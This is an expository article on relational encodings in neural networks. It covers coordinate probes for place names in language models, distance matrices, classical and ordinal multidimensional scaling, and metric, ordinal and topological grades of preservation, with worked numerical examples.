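# How neural networks encode distances and relations without absolute coordinates

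## Positions, distances and what a relational encoding is

A relational encoding is an arrangement of a neural network's internal states that mirrors the layout of a set of things in the world without giving the position of any one of them. For example, a network that processes city names may have similar internal states for Paris and Brussels and dissimilar ones for Paris and Tokyo. These similarities may roughly match the real distances between thousands of cities, even if nobody can find a latitude for Paris inside the network. Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman set out the idea in psychology in 1970, and most of its vocabulary comes from geometry. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, now use the idea to find out how much of the world's layout a network has learned from its training data.

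### Activations and the coordinate probe

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to every vector, drawing on the tokens that came before, so the vector for "York" comes to depend on whether "New" precedes it. An activation is the vector at a token's position after a given layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) gives the usual reason for taking the activation at the last token of an input, which is that only this position has drawn on all the others in a model that works from left to right. An activation in Meta's openly released Llama models can have 4,096 numbers.

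The numbers in a network's activations are unlabeled, so researchers look for information in them by training a probe, a second and much simpler model. In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the network maps an input x to an activation f_l(x) at layer l, and the probe g maps that activation to a property z. Training the probe does not change the network. When z is a position, g is a coordinate probe.

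*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) describes the best-known coordinate probe, built for the Llama-2 models. Gurnee and Tegmark ran 39,585 place names through each model and saved the activation at the last token of each name, at every layer. They then fitted a ridge regression, which learns weights that turn the activation into a latitude and longitude, and penalises large weights to discourage memorising. They tested it on names it had not seen and scored it with R², the share of the variation in the true coordinates that the predictions account for. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average location, and a bad probe can fall below 0. The smallest model, Llama-2-7B, reached 0.88. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis with nearly the same result, and found that half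 the predictions for 5,984 test places fell within about 760 km of the true location.

Whether 0.88 is impressive depends on what else could produce it. Barenholtz ran the same regression on static word embeddings, an older technique without layers that gives each word one vector, the same in every context, based on the words that occur near it. Those embeddings scored between 0.50 and 0.59. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes a general rule for such comparisons, which is to report a floor (what simple inputs already predict), a ceiling (what the full input could predict), and how much of the gap between them the probe recovers. In a network that Garg trained to pool the results of several studies, the raw probe score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed, because the new data contained less of the information, but the share of the gap recovered stayed near 0.8.

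Gurnee and Tegmark described how a probe could score highly even if the network had no map. Suppose the activations only mark which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country, all at right angles to each other. The probe is trained on the true coordinates of many places in each country, so it can learn to assign France's latitude and longitude to the French direction, and Japan's to the Japanese one. It will then put every place near the centre of its country. The layout of the world is in the probe's weights, and the network encodes nothing about where France lies relative to Japan. In Barenholtz's figures, a predictor that is given only each place's country and always predicts that country's average position scores 0.96 on latitude and 0.97 on longitude, well above Llama-2-7B.

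To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predictions landed closer to its true location than its own prediction did, so chance gives 0.5. For Llama-2-7B, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.170. The left-out countries tended to land in the right direction but at the wrong spot. They took this as weak evidence that the network has a layout in its own frame (its own choice of origin and axes), and that the probe memorises the conversion from that frame to latitude and longitude. They conceded that a hierarchy of group markers might produce the same result. When Barenholtz later left out whole continents, every set of vectors, including Llama-2's, did worse than a constant guess. The coordinate score can't show whether this is because the network has no layout at the scale of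 continents or because it has one that a linear probe fails to extend.

A probe also can't show whether a network uses the information it finds, a distinction drawn in *What do your logits know?* (2026). Testing that takes an intervention. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas studied a network trained on random routes through Manhattan. They replaced the network's internal representation of its position with that of an intersection next to the destination, then checked whether its next move would reach the destination. This worked in at least one case for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. The network still made illegal turns on long routes, so it navigated unreliably even though it used its internal layout.

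### Distances between items and between activations

A coordinate probe deals with items one at a time. The alternative is to deal with pairs, and geometry supplies the exact terms. A metric space is a set together with a rule d that gives a number for every pair of members and meets four conditions:

- d(x, x) = 0: nothing is any distance from itself.
- d(x, y) > 0 whenever x and y differ.
- d(x, y) = d(y, x): the way back is as long as the way there.
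- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z): a detour through y never shortens the trip. This is the triangle inequality.

Cities with the distances between them over the Earth's surface form a metric space. A table of all those distances is a distance matrix. For four capitals, in kilometres and rounded to the nearest ten, it looks like this:

| | Paris | Berlin | Madrid | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0 | 880 | 1,050 | 1,110 |
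| Berlin | 880 | 0 | 1,870 | 1,180 |
| Madrid | 1,050 | 1,870 | 0 | 1,360 |
| Rome | 1,110 | 1,180 | 1,360 | 0 |

The table illustrates the conditions. Its diagonal is zero, it is symmetric across the diagonal, and the distance from Berlin to Madrid is 1,930 km through Paris but 1,870 km directly.

A metric space can contain things other than places, such as years or dates. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) uses a metric space to define each feature that a model might represent, so the choice of distance is part of the claim about what a network represents. The distance between two years is the difference between their numbers. The distance between two dates is the shorter way round a circle of 365 days, so 31 December and 1 January are one day apart.

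Comparing activations also requires a distance, and researchers mostly use one of two. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance √(Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²), where aᵢ and bᵢ are matching entries of the vectors a and b. Cosine distance, 1 − (a · b)/(‖a‖ ‖b‖), compares direction and ignores length. Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Cosine distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

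Cosine distance is not strictly a metric. Two vectors that point in the same direction but have different lengths are distinct, yet their cosine distance is 0. Cosine distance also breaks the triangle inequality. For vectors at 0°, 45° and 90°, the distance between neighbors is about 0.29, so the two steps add up to less than the direct distance of 1. In practice this often does no harm. If every activation has length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, so both give the same ranking of pairs. Without that rescaling, the rankings can differ. Adding the same vector to every activation preserves all Euclidean distances but changes the cosine distances, because they depend on angles measured from the origin.

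An isometry is a mapping from one metric space to another that preserves every distance. Strictly, the distances must be equal, but kilometres and activations share no unit, so the useful version allows one overall scale factor. In this version, f is an isometry if there is a single positive number c such that d′(f(x), f(y)) = c · d(x, y) for every pair of points x and y. An accurate street plan at a scale of 1:10,000 qualifies, and still does if it is moved, rotated or mirrored. Modell and colleagues proved a result of this form for language models. They assume that activations match feature values one to one and continuously, and that at short range cosine similarity falls smoothly as the distance between feature values grows. Under these assumptions, the length of any path through the activations is the length of the corresponding path through the feature values multiplied by the same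 constant.

### Second-order isomorphism

Shepard and Chipman were concerned with minds, and with an old puzzle about how something in the head can resemble something outside it. The plainest kind of resemblance consists in shared properties, as when a photograph of a tomato is red and round. O'Brien, in *How Does Mind Matter?*, calls this first-order resemblance and points out that it cannot be the general basis of mental representation, given what is known about brains. Shepard and Chipman moved the comparison up a level, from the objects to the relations among them. The mental representation of a square need not be square, they wrote, but it should lie closer to that of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. They called a match of this sort, between relations among objects and relations among representations, a second-order isomorphism. (In mathematics an isomorphism is a one-to-one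 matching that preserves structure.)

O'Brien uses the example of a thermostat, in which a strip made of two metals bends as the room's temperature changes. A curve has nothing in common with a temperature, but the order of the curves matches the order of the temperatures, so the device can use the strip to control a furnace. The main objection is that the curves also match anything else with the same order, so the match alone does not determine what they represent. O'Brien answers that the system's behaviour determines this, because the strip switches a furnace on and off, which connects it to the room's temperature.

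The same idea applies to language models with little change. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) took 18 words for states of water, from "ice" to "steam", and a scale of Celsius temperatures, and extracted a vector for each from a small model, gemma-2-2b. Within each group, they computed the differences between vectors (from icy water to boiling water, say, or from 1 °C to 100 °C), then the cosine distance between every two differences. The entries in the two resulting distance matrices had a similar rank order, with a correlation of 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 when words were paired with temperatures at random. Yet matching differences in the two groups were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.07. This shows that two groups of vectors in a working network can have similar arrangements while sharing little of a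 common direction for "warmer". The test compares two parts of one model, so it does not directly show how either part relates to the outside world.

### Coordinates, pairs and relations

Three documents about the same cities help to pin down what makes an encoding relational.

A list of coordinates gives each city's position separately. Paris, for example, is at 48.9° north, 2.4° east. Each entry can be understood without the others, but only by someone who knows the reference frame, in this case the equator and the Greenwich meridian. French mapmakers once measured longitude from Paris, and switching between the two conventions changes every longitude on the list but leaves the distances between cities the same.

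A mileage chart, the triangular table in the back of a road atlas, stores the distance between each pair of places but not their positions. Each entry is independent, so a misprint in the Paris–Rome cell doesn't affect the others, and the format allows entries that violate the triangle inequality. The chart also grows quickly with the number of places. It would need about 783 million entries for the 39,585 places in Gurnee and Tegmark's data.

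A map that shows each city as a dot, with no grid or north arrow, is a relational encoding. A dot means nothing on its own, and the map works just as well upside down. The distances between cities follow from the positions of the dots, so moving one dot changes its distance to all the others at once.

Let φ(x) be the activation for item x, and let R be a relation or a distance among the items. Then φ encodes R relationally if a single rule S, applied to φ(x) and φ(y), gives a value that matches R(x, y) for every pair, and if S depends only on how the activations relate to one another. A table that stores each pair's relation separately does not qualify, because the same rule must work for all pairs. The second condition means that the encoding needs no particular origin or axes. If S is Euclidean distance, shifting or rotating all the activations together leaves its values unchanged, whereas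 cosine distance is preserved under rotation but not under shifts. If S and R are both distances and match exactly up to scale, φ is an isometry up to scale. Looser matches may preserve only the ranking of the distances, or only which items are neighbors.

If every country had its own marker, equal in length and at right angles to all the others, the markers would not meet the definition of a relational encoding, because France would be exactly as far from Belgium as from Japan. A probe trained to predict coordinates could still score well by learning the geography itself. The distance matrix of the activations would reveal the lack of any layout, because every pair of countries would be equally far apart.

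Positions and distances are nevertheless closely related. Coordinates determine the mileage chart, and a complete and accurate chart determines the map, except for which way is north and whether it is mirrored. The two are less closely related inside a network. Two directions out of 4,096 might hold latitude and longitude while the rest vary with a city's language, size or fame. A coordinate probe would then succeed even though distances between whole activations matched geography poorly.

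*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard et al., 2021) used a coordinate probe and a second probe that took the vectors of two countries and predicted whether they share a border. The second probe might pick up the layout from the network, or it might learn the borders from its own training examples, just as the coordinate probe could learn where France is. Belinkov notes that some methods avoid this problem because they have no parameters to train. One is representational similarity analysis, which correlates two distance matrices.

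Even then, a researcher has to pick the relation to test for. In the Manhattan network, Beckmann and colleagues grouped intersections by which turns are legal there, and for 91% of them the internal vector was closer to the average of its own group than to that of any other. Intersections close together on the street plan also tended to have similar vectors, but this pattern was weaker, and a researcher who tested only for street distance would have missed the stronger grouping by legal turns.

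Suppose the distances among a network's activations for city names follow the distances on the ground, but every attempt to read off a latitude fails. The network then contains some of the world's layout, perhaps only because nearby places appear in texts with the same words. It may or may not use that layout when it answers a question about a journey. What do such preserved relations show about a network, and do they amount to a map?

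## How distances can survive when coordinate probes fail

The mathematician Isaac Schoenberg proved in 1935 that a complete table of straight-line distances determines a map, except for its position, rotation and reflection. So if a network's activations preserved real distances exactly, in one frame, a linear coordinate probe would have to succeed. A failed probe therefore means that some premise is false, but several premises can fail while much of the distance structure survives.

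### Recovering a map from its distances

Write xᵢ for the position of item i and dᵢⱼ for the distance between items i and j. Multiplying out the square gives

dᵢⱼ² = ‖xᵢ‖² + ‖xⱼ‖² − 2 xᵢ · xⱼ

The last term contains the inner product xᵢ · xⱼ, the same sum of products that appears in cosine distance. A table of the inner products of all pairs is a Gram matrix, and the points follow from it. The obstacle is the two squared lengths, which depend on where the origin is, and distances don't reveal that. The way round it is to put the origin at the average of all the points. Liberti and Lavor (2015), in *Six mathematical gems from the history of Distance Geometry*, go through the algebra line by line. Averaging the equation over i, over j and over both eliminates the lengths and leaves

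xᵢ · xⱼ = −½ (dᵢⱼ² − rᵢ − rⱼ + m)

where rᵢ is the average of row i in the table of squared distances and m is the average of the whole table. This step is known as double centring, because every row and column of the result averages zero.

Take a rectangle 4 units wide and 3 high, with corners A, B, C and D in order around the edge and AB as a long side. The squared distances are 16 along the long sides, 9 along the short sides and 25 across the diagonals:

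| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 16 | 25 | 9 |
| B | 16 | 0 | 9 | 25 |
| C | 25 | 9 | 0 | 16 |
| D | 9 | 25 | 16 | 0 |

Every row averages 12.5, and so does the whole table, so each inner product is half of what remains when the squared distance is taken from 12.5:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.25 | −1.75 | −6.25 | 1.75 |
| B | −1.75 | 6.25 | 1.75 | −6.25 |
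| C | −6.25 | 1.75 | 6.25 | −1.75 |
| D | 1.75 | −6.25 | −1.75 | 6.25 |

The last step uses eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. This Gram matrix has eigenvalues 16, 9, 0 and 0, and only two are nonzero because the rectangle is flat. Scaled to length 1, the eigenvector for 16 is ½(−1, 1, 1, −1) and the one for 9 is ½(−1, −1, 1, 1). Multiplying each by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the horizontal positions (−2, 2, 2, −2) and the vertical positions (−1.5, −1.5, 1.5, 1.5). This puts corner A at (−2, −1.5), B at (2, −1.5), C at (2, 1.5) and D at (−2, 1.5), which is the rectangle centred on the origin.

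This procedure is classical multidimensional scaling. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, credit Schoenberg with the method for exact distances, and Young and Householder (1938) with approximating a layout in fewer dimensions by keeping only the largest eigenvalues. The eigenvalues also show whether a table of distances fits flat space, because a negative one rules it out. For example, if four towns are evenly spaced on a ring road, each might be 1 unit from its neighbours and 2 units from the town opposite, measured along the road. The eigenvalues are then 2, 2, 0 and −1, so no four points in a flat space of any dimension have those straight-line distances.

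Distances that slightly violate the triangle inequality can still produce a good map. In *Euclidean Distance Matrices*, Dokmanić, Parhizkar and colleagues (2015) applied the method to train times between five Swiss cities. These times violate the inequality because Lausanne to Zürich takes 128 minutes in their table, while the legs through Bern add up to 122. The recovered layout still matched the real map well after they rotated and rescaled it.

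### Origin, compass direction and handedness

They had to rotate it because distances don't determine the coordinate frame. A shift cancels out of every difference xᵢ − xⱼ, and a rotation or reflection leaves every inner product unchanged. For the rectangle, the same calculation could have produced the mirror image, because reversing the signs of an eigenvector gives an equally good eigenvector. Adding more cities to the table wouldn't determine the origin, the direction of north or the handedness of the map (whether it is mirrored), so these have to come from other information.

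A few anchors, meaning items with known positions, are enough to turn distances into coordinates. If A is known to be at (0, 0), that fixes the shift. Placing B at (4, 0) also fixes the rotation, but C could still be at (4, 3) or (4, −3). A third anchor anywhere off the line AB rules out one of these. A layout in d dimensions needs d + 1 anchors that don't all lie in a space of fewer dimensions, and they also fix the scale if the units are unknown. When the distances are noisy, it is better to use more anchors and choose the rotation and reflection that fit them best, which is called Procrustes alignment.

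### Why exact distances guarantee a working probe

Suppose one of the two sets of points is a set of activations, the other is the real positions of the same items, and all distances match up to scale. After centring and rescaling, the two sets have the same Gram matrix. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) prove in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that a linear, distance-preserving map then takes one set to the other. This map exists because the squared length of any weighted sum of vectors depends only on the weights and the Gram matrix. If a combination of activations sums to zero, the same combination of positions must too, so the map never has to send one activation to two places. Adding the means back makes the map affine, which is the form of a linear probe with an intercept.

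Such a probe would need very little training data. For positions in a plane, the activations would lie on a flat sheet in a 4,096-dimensional space, and three labelled places not in a line would be enough to determine the probe's output everywhere on that sheet. In practice, coordinate probes need far more data and still make errors, so real activations do not meet the conditions exactly.

### Frames that move between contexts

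The guarantee holds only if all the activations share one frame. Suppose a network represents the rectangle perfectly in two contexts, but rotated by 180° in the second. Corner A is at (−2, −1.5) in the first context and at (2, 1.5) in the second, where C used to be. The best linear probe trained on both contexts predicts the centre of the rectangle every time, so its R² is 0, even though both distance matrices are perfect. The same happens with many contexts in randomly rotated frames, because the rotations average out to zero, and so does the pooled correlation between activations and positions.

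A shift often harms a pooled probe less than a rotation does. If the second context moves the rectangle 10 units along its long side instead of rotating it, the probe scores 0.14 on the horizontal coordinate but can still recover the vertical one. A shift in a direction that the layout doesn't use need not affect the probe. If the contexts contain the same items, subtracting each context's average removes the shift.

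The best-known case of a flipping frame comes from OthelloGPT, a small transformer that learned to continue records of Othello games with legal moves. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that non-linear probes could read the board from its activations but linear ones did poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network marks each piece as belonging to the current player or the opponent, so the encoding of black and white swaps with every move. A linear probe that classified squares as black, white or empty was about 75% accurate, while one that classified them as the current player's, the opponent's or empty reached 99.5%. Adding the second probe's directions to the activations changed which moves the network predicted as legal, so the network was using this encoding. *Automatically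 Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites later evidence that a linear encoding of the board appears even in transformers with one layer and one attention head.

Language models provide an example of a shifting frame. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave models lists of facts such as "Alice eats the apple" and "Bob eats the pear", and recorded the activation after a question about one of them. Zhou hypothesizes that this activation is the sum of an offset specific to the list and an "address" for the fact's place in the order, with the same addresses used across lists. Subtracting one activation from another in the same list cancels the offset, so moving from the first fact to the second should change the activation in the same way in every list. With new names, the change had an average cosine of 0.93, 0.88 and 0.92 with the vector that Zhou had averaged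 over other lists, in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models respectively. Adding such vectors to activations from new four-fact lists switched the answer to the intended fact in 84%, 54% and 36% of cases, while random vectors of the same length almost never did. The addresses are only an approximation, though, and explained between 29% and 66% of the variation that remained after Zhou removed the offsets.

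Context can also alter the distances themselves. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave six models the same texts or images under different prompts, such as "Are there people?" and "How many people?", and looked for the simplest map from the activations under one prompt to those under another. A shift explained the largest share of the change. But the ranking of distances also changed, which shifts, rotations and uniform scaling can't cause. Under the counting prompt, for example, images with similar numbers of people moved closer together. Affine maps, which can also stretch and shear, were the simplest maps that nearly reproduced the new arrangement.

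*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe that separated true from false answers to yes/no questions. After a long conversation about the model's own consciousness, the probe still worked for general science questions, but true and false answers to questions on the conversation's topic had swapped sides. Subtracting the conversation's average would not have repaired the probe, because shifting every representation by the same amount can't reverse the difference between true and false answers.

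### Bent layouts

A curved layout can preserve every distance along the curve even when a linear probe recovers the coordinate poorly. Suppose activations for the days of the year form a perfect circle, with distances around the circle proportional to the time between dates. The best linear probe for the day number, from 1 to 365, has an R² of about 0.61. It can't do better because 31 December and 1 January are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the numbering. If a timeline winds into a flat spiral of five nearly touching turns, R² falls to about 0.02, although the geodesic distances along the spiral are still correct.

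Modell and colleagues found that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, represents the years of the twentieth century in order along a curve. They isolated the part of each activation that represented the year, linked each year to its ten nearest neighbours, and measured the shortest route along those links from 1900 to every other year. Ordering the years by this distance gave a rank correlation of over 0.99 with their true order.

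Bending can also help a linear probe if the curve bends into new dimensions. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives word embeddings whose components rise and fall like waves along the timeline, each at a higher frequency than the last. Each extra component lets a linear probe place a year more precisely. On the circle of dates, adding a component that completes two waves a year can raise the best R² from 0.61 to 0.76, and adding another that completes three can raise it to 0.83.

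Sometimes a linear probe fails because the coordinate it targets is not a linear function of position. Suva in Fiji and Apia in Samoa are about 1,150 km apart, but their longitudes are 178° east and 172° west, which differ by 350 when written as 178 and −172. A network that perfectly represented positions on a globe would fail a linear test for longitude there, but would pass one for each city's three coordinates relative to the Earth's centre.

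### Stretched distances and lost long distances

A coordinate probe could fail on a region left out of its training even though the network ranks distances correctly. One way this could happen is if the activations preserve the square roots of distances. Towns at kilometres 0, 1 and 2 of a straight road are 1, 1 and 2 km apart. The square roots are 1, 1 and 1.41, so the three towns form a right-angled corner in the activations. With more towns, each new stretch of road is at right angles to all the earlier ones. The distances keep their ranking, but a ridge probe trained on towns 0 to 5 will place towns 6, 7 and 8 all near kilometre 5, because they differ from town 5 only in directions that never varied in training. In 1962, Shepard introduced methods that use only the ranking of distances, and these can still recover the road.

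Other distortions compress the long distances. *How can classical multidimensional scaling go wrong?* (2021) quotes a second theorem of Schoenberg's, from 1938, which implies that any set of points in flat space can be mapped to unit vectors whose inner products are e^(−d²), where d is the original distance between two points. Original distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 then become 1.12, 1.40, 1.41 and 1.41. The distances keep their order in principle, but a little noise makes the long ones indistinguishable, and only the local neighbourhoods remain.

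Diaconis, Goel and Holmes studied how classical scaling handles distances that are accurate only at short range. Given exact distances between evenly spaced points on a line, the method recovers the points perfectly, except that their order may be reversed. When they replaced each distance d with 1 − e^(−d), which is close to d only when d is small, the line bent into a horseshoe. They also found one horseshoe for each party when they compared 401 members of the US House of Representatives by how often they disagreed in 669 votes in 2005.

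Short distances alone may not determine a shape. Four rods of equal length, hinged at the corners, can form a square or any number of other rhombuses, and only the lengths of the diagonals distinguish them. An affine probe could undo that distortion, but it could not reassemble a road atlas whose pages had been cut out and pinned to a wall at random positions and angles. Distances within each page would still be right, but no single affine map would put all the pages back.

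### Too few labelled items

Even when a good probe exists, the training data may not be enough to find it. Suppose towns at kilometres 0, 1 and 2 have the slightly inaccurate activations (0, 0), (1.1, 0.01) and (2, 0). A probe with an intercept and two weights can fit all three exactly, but only by giving the second number a weight of −10. If a fourth town, at kilometre 3, has the activation (3, 0.1), the probe places it at kilometre 2. Yet the distances from the fourth town's activation to the other three are all within 0.1 of the true distances.

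A probe can usually fit its training labels perfectly, even shuffled ones, when there are no more labelled items than dimensions. Karkada and colleagues saw this overfitting when they decoded years from word embeddings. As they gave the probe more components, its error on new years peaked when there were as many components as training years. The penalty in ridge regression limits this overfitting. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes had many more place names than dimensions, so a shortage of labels is unlikely to explain their errors.

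### Probes that succeed when distances fail

However, a successful coordinate probe doesn't guarantee that the activations preserve distances. If we add a third number to each corner of the rectangle, 50 for A and C and −50 for B and D, as if it marked the language spoken there, a probe that reads the first two numbers still recovers the positions perfectly. But every side of the rectangle is now about 100 units long, while diagonally opposite corners are still 5 units apart. The corners that are farthest apart in the world are therefore closest together in the activations.

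In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) studied small networks trained on geometric questions about cities. A linear probe could read coordinates from most of the networks that learned a single task, although the overall layouts of their representations ranged from threads to fragmented clusters.

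## Metric, ordinal and topological preservation

Metric, ordinal and topological preservation are three grades for describing exactly what information a transformation destroys. Winding a timeline into a spiral, replacing distances with their square roots and cutting up a road atlas each destroy different information. Anyone claiming that a network achieves one of these grades has to specify two distances, one in the world and one among activations, because a spiral can preserve distances along the curve but not straight-line distances.

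Let f take each item to its activation, with distance d among the items and d′ among the activations.

- Metric preservation: f is an isometry up to scale, so it multiplies every distance by the same positive number.
- Ordinal preservation: d(x, y) < d(z, w) exactly when d′(f(x), f(y)) < d′(f(z), f(w)), for any four items.
- Topological preservation: f is a homeomorphism, a one-to-one matching that is continuous in both directions. Items that close in on a limit have activations that close in on the matching limit, and vice versa.

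| Grade | Distortions it permits | What a system can still compute | Usual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Shifts, rotations, reflections and one change of scale (also bending, if d′ runs along a curve or surface) | Lengths of single trips and whole routes, up to a unit | Straight-line fit or Pearson correlation between the two sets of distances |
| Ordinal | Any stretching that keeps the ranking of distances | Nearest neighbours, and which of two places is closer | Rank correlation of distances, or the share of three-item comparisons that agree |
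| Topological | Any bending and stretching without tearing or gluing | Connectedness, loops and branches, and order along a line up to reversal | Persistent homology, or order along an estimated curve |

An encoding that preserves only the order of distances can rank their sums wrongly. A trip with legs of 1 and 5 km is shorter than one with legs of 3 and 4 km. If the activations encode squared distances, single legs are still ranked correctly, but the first trip comes out longer, at 26 against 25. An encoding that preserves only topology can even change which points are nearest neighbours. If a road is stretched so that towns at kilometres 0, 1 and 3 move to 0, 5 and 6, the towns stay in order, but the middle town's nearest neighbour changes from the first town to the third.

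The Pearson correlation is a slightly lenient test of isometry because it equals 1 for any increasing linear relation. Adding 5 to every distance would still give a correlation of 1, although it changes the ratios between distances. Distances along an open curve can't all include such a constant, because the lengths of the curve's segments must add up to its total length.

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales of measurement in a similar way, by the changes that leave their information intact. A ratio scale, such as length, allows only a change of unit. An interval scale, such as Celsius temperature, also allows a new zero. An ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, allows any increasing transformation, and a nominal scale, such as the numbers on football shirts, allows any one-to-one relabelling. Metric preservation puts distances on a ratio scale, and ordinal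 preservation puts them on an ordinal scale. Topological preservation has no exact counterpart, but on a line a continuous one-to-one map always rises or always falls, so it puts positions on an ordinal scale, except that their order may be reversed. This is weaker than ordinal preservation, which keeps the ranking of the distances between items.

### What rankings of distances determine

Ordinal data often come as triplet comparisons, which record whether A is closer to B or to C. Psychologists collect them by asking people, and researchers can compute them from a network's activations. Non-metric scaling reconstructs a layout of points from these comparisons. In *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, Arias-Castro (2015) credits Shepard's 1962 papers and Joseph Kruskal's 1964 papers as the pioneering work.

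Kruskal's procedure starts from a guessed layout of points. Suppose the ranking requires AB < AC < BC, but in the current layout AB is 3, AC is 2 and BC is 4. The procedure sets as targets the closest numbers that don't violate the ranking, which are 2.5, 2.5 and 4. To measure the misfit, called stress, it divides the sum of the squared differences between distances and targets by the sum of the squared distances, then takes the square root. Here the stress is √(0.5/29), or about 0.13. The procedure moves the points a little to lower the stress, recalculates the targets and repeats.

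With enough points, the ranking of the distances between them nearly determines the distances themselves, up to a change of scale. Mathematicians had conjectured this since the 1960s, and Kleindessner and von Luxburg (2014) proved it in *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding*. Their theorem covers points that fill a suitable region of d-dimensional space more and more densely. A connected region made of finitely many open balls is one example. If a second set of points in d dimensions has the same ranking of distances, then as the number of points grows, it must approach a copy of the first set that differs only by a shift, rotation, reflection and change of scale.

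Shepard argued in 1966 that, in the idealised case where the points fill the whole space, any map that preserves the ranking of distances must be a similarity. Arias-Castro, Berenfeld and Kane (2023) retrace his argument in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal Unfolding and External Unfolding*. All points at one distance from a centre form a sphere, and a map that preserves the ranking must send them to another sphere. The only maps that send every sphere to a sphere are similarities and those that involve an inversion, which turns space inside out around some sphere. An inversion does not preserve the ranking, so the map must be a similarity.

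Arias-Castro later showed that triplet comparisons are enough, without comparisons between pairs that share no item. When all comparisons are available, the error shrinks in proportion to the largest gap between the points. Arias-Castro and colleagues also showed that the points need to become dense only in one small ball, because comparisons with points in that ball determine the positions of all the others.

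The theorem gives no such guarantee for a handful of points. Towns at kilometres 0, 1 and 3 have the same ranking of distances as towns at 0, 1 and 10. Extra points narrow the possibilities. If the positions of some landmarks are known, learning that a town is closer to one landmark than to another places it on one side of the line midway between them. These lines cut the plane into cells, and the town could be anywhere in its cell. On a straight road with landmarks at kilometres 0 and 10, the ranking shows only which side of kilometre 5 the town is on. Landmarks at every kilometre have midpoints every half kilometre, so they locate a town between them to within 500 metres. In practice a moderate number of points can be enough. *Lens depth function and k-relative neighborhood graph* (2016) shows an algorithm recovering 100 points in the plane almost perfectly, up to similarity, from ordinal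 statements alone.

The theorem also requires both sets of points to have the same number of dimensions. When the road's distances were replaced by their square roots, their ranking was preserved only by adding a dimension for each new stretch. *Fast Stochastic Ordinal Embedding with Variance Reduction and Adaptive Step Size* (2019) cites a standard result that n points in n − 2 dimensions can satisfy any ranking of their distances. Activations with 4,096 numbers could therefore match any ranking of the distances between up to 4,098 items. Activations that correctly rank the distances between cities are real evidence of geographical structure, but the ranking doesn't establish that they form a flat map.

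The proofs for Euclidean space also don't carry over directly to points on a sphere, such as activations rescaled to length 1 or cities on a globe. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026) points out that these proofs assume points that are dense in an open region of the space, and that the surface of a sphere contains no such region.

### Homeomorphisms and persistent homology

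A homeomorphism preserves the number of separate pieces, holes and branching points. It can't turn a line segment into a circle, because removing an interior point splits the segment in two but removing a point from the circle leaves one piece. This matters when researchers look for order along a single axis. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) examined the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B and found a correlation of about 0.81 between the digits' order and their positions along one of the main axes of variation, but only 0.41 for the months. The months form a cycle, which can't be placed on a line without distortion. Karkada and colleagues trace circular representations of the months to word statistics in which how often two months appear together depends only on the time between them.

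For finite data, topological preservation is no stronger than Stevens's nominal scale. Each of 100 distinct activations has a gap around it that contains none of the others, so every map from the set is continuous. Every one-to-one map between finite sets is therefore a homeomorphism, even one that shuffles the years at random. A meaningful claim has to be about a continuous shape from which the activations are samples, so it depends on the method used to estimate that shape.

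Persistent homology links every pair of points closer than some threshold and fills in a triangle whenever all three of its sides are present. As the threshold rises from zero, the method records when each separate piece and each loop appears and disappears. For example, twelve points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 join into a ring at a threshold of 0.52, when each point links to its two neighbours. The hole lasts until the threshold reaches 1.73, when large triangles fill it. Twelve evenly spaced points on a line join into one piece without ever forming a loop. Researchers generally treat features that last over a wide range of thresholds as part of the shape, and brief ones as noise.

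However, the method ignores labels, so the result would be the same if the twelve points were months in a random order around the circle. Testing whether a loop represents the calendar also requires checking that December is next to January.

### Distances along a curve

Modell and colleagues tested both topological and metric preservation in language models. They treat each feature as a metric space, so a feature can be a single point, a tree, a line or a circle. Their first hypothesis is that values correspond to activations through a continuous one-to-one map φ, which sends each value to a vector of length 1. If the set of values is compact (roughly, closed and bounded), the inverse map is also continuous, so φ is a homeomorphism.

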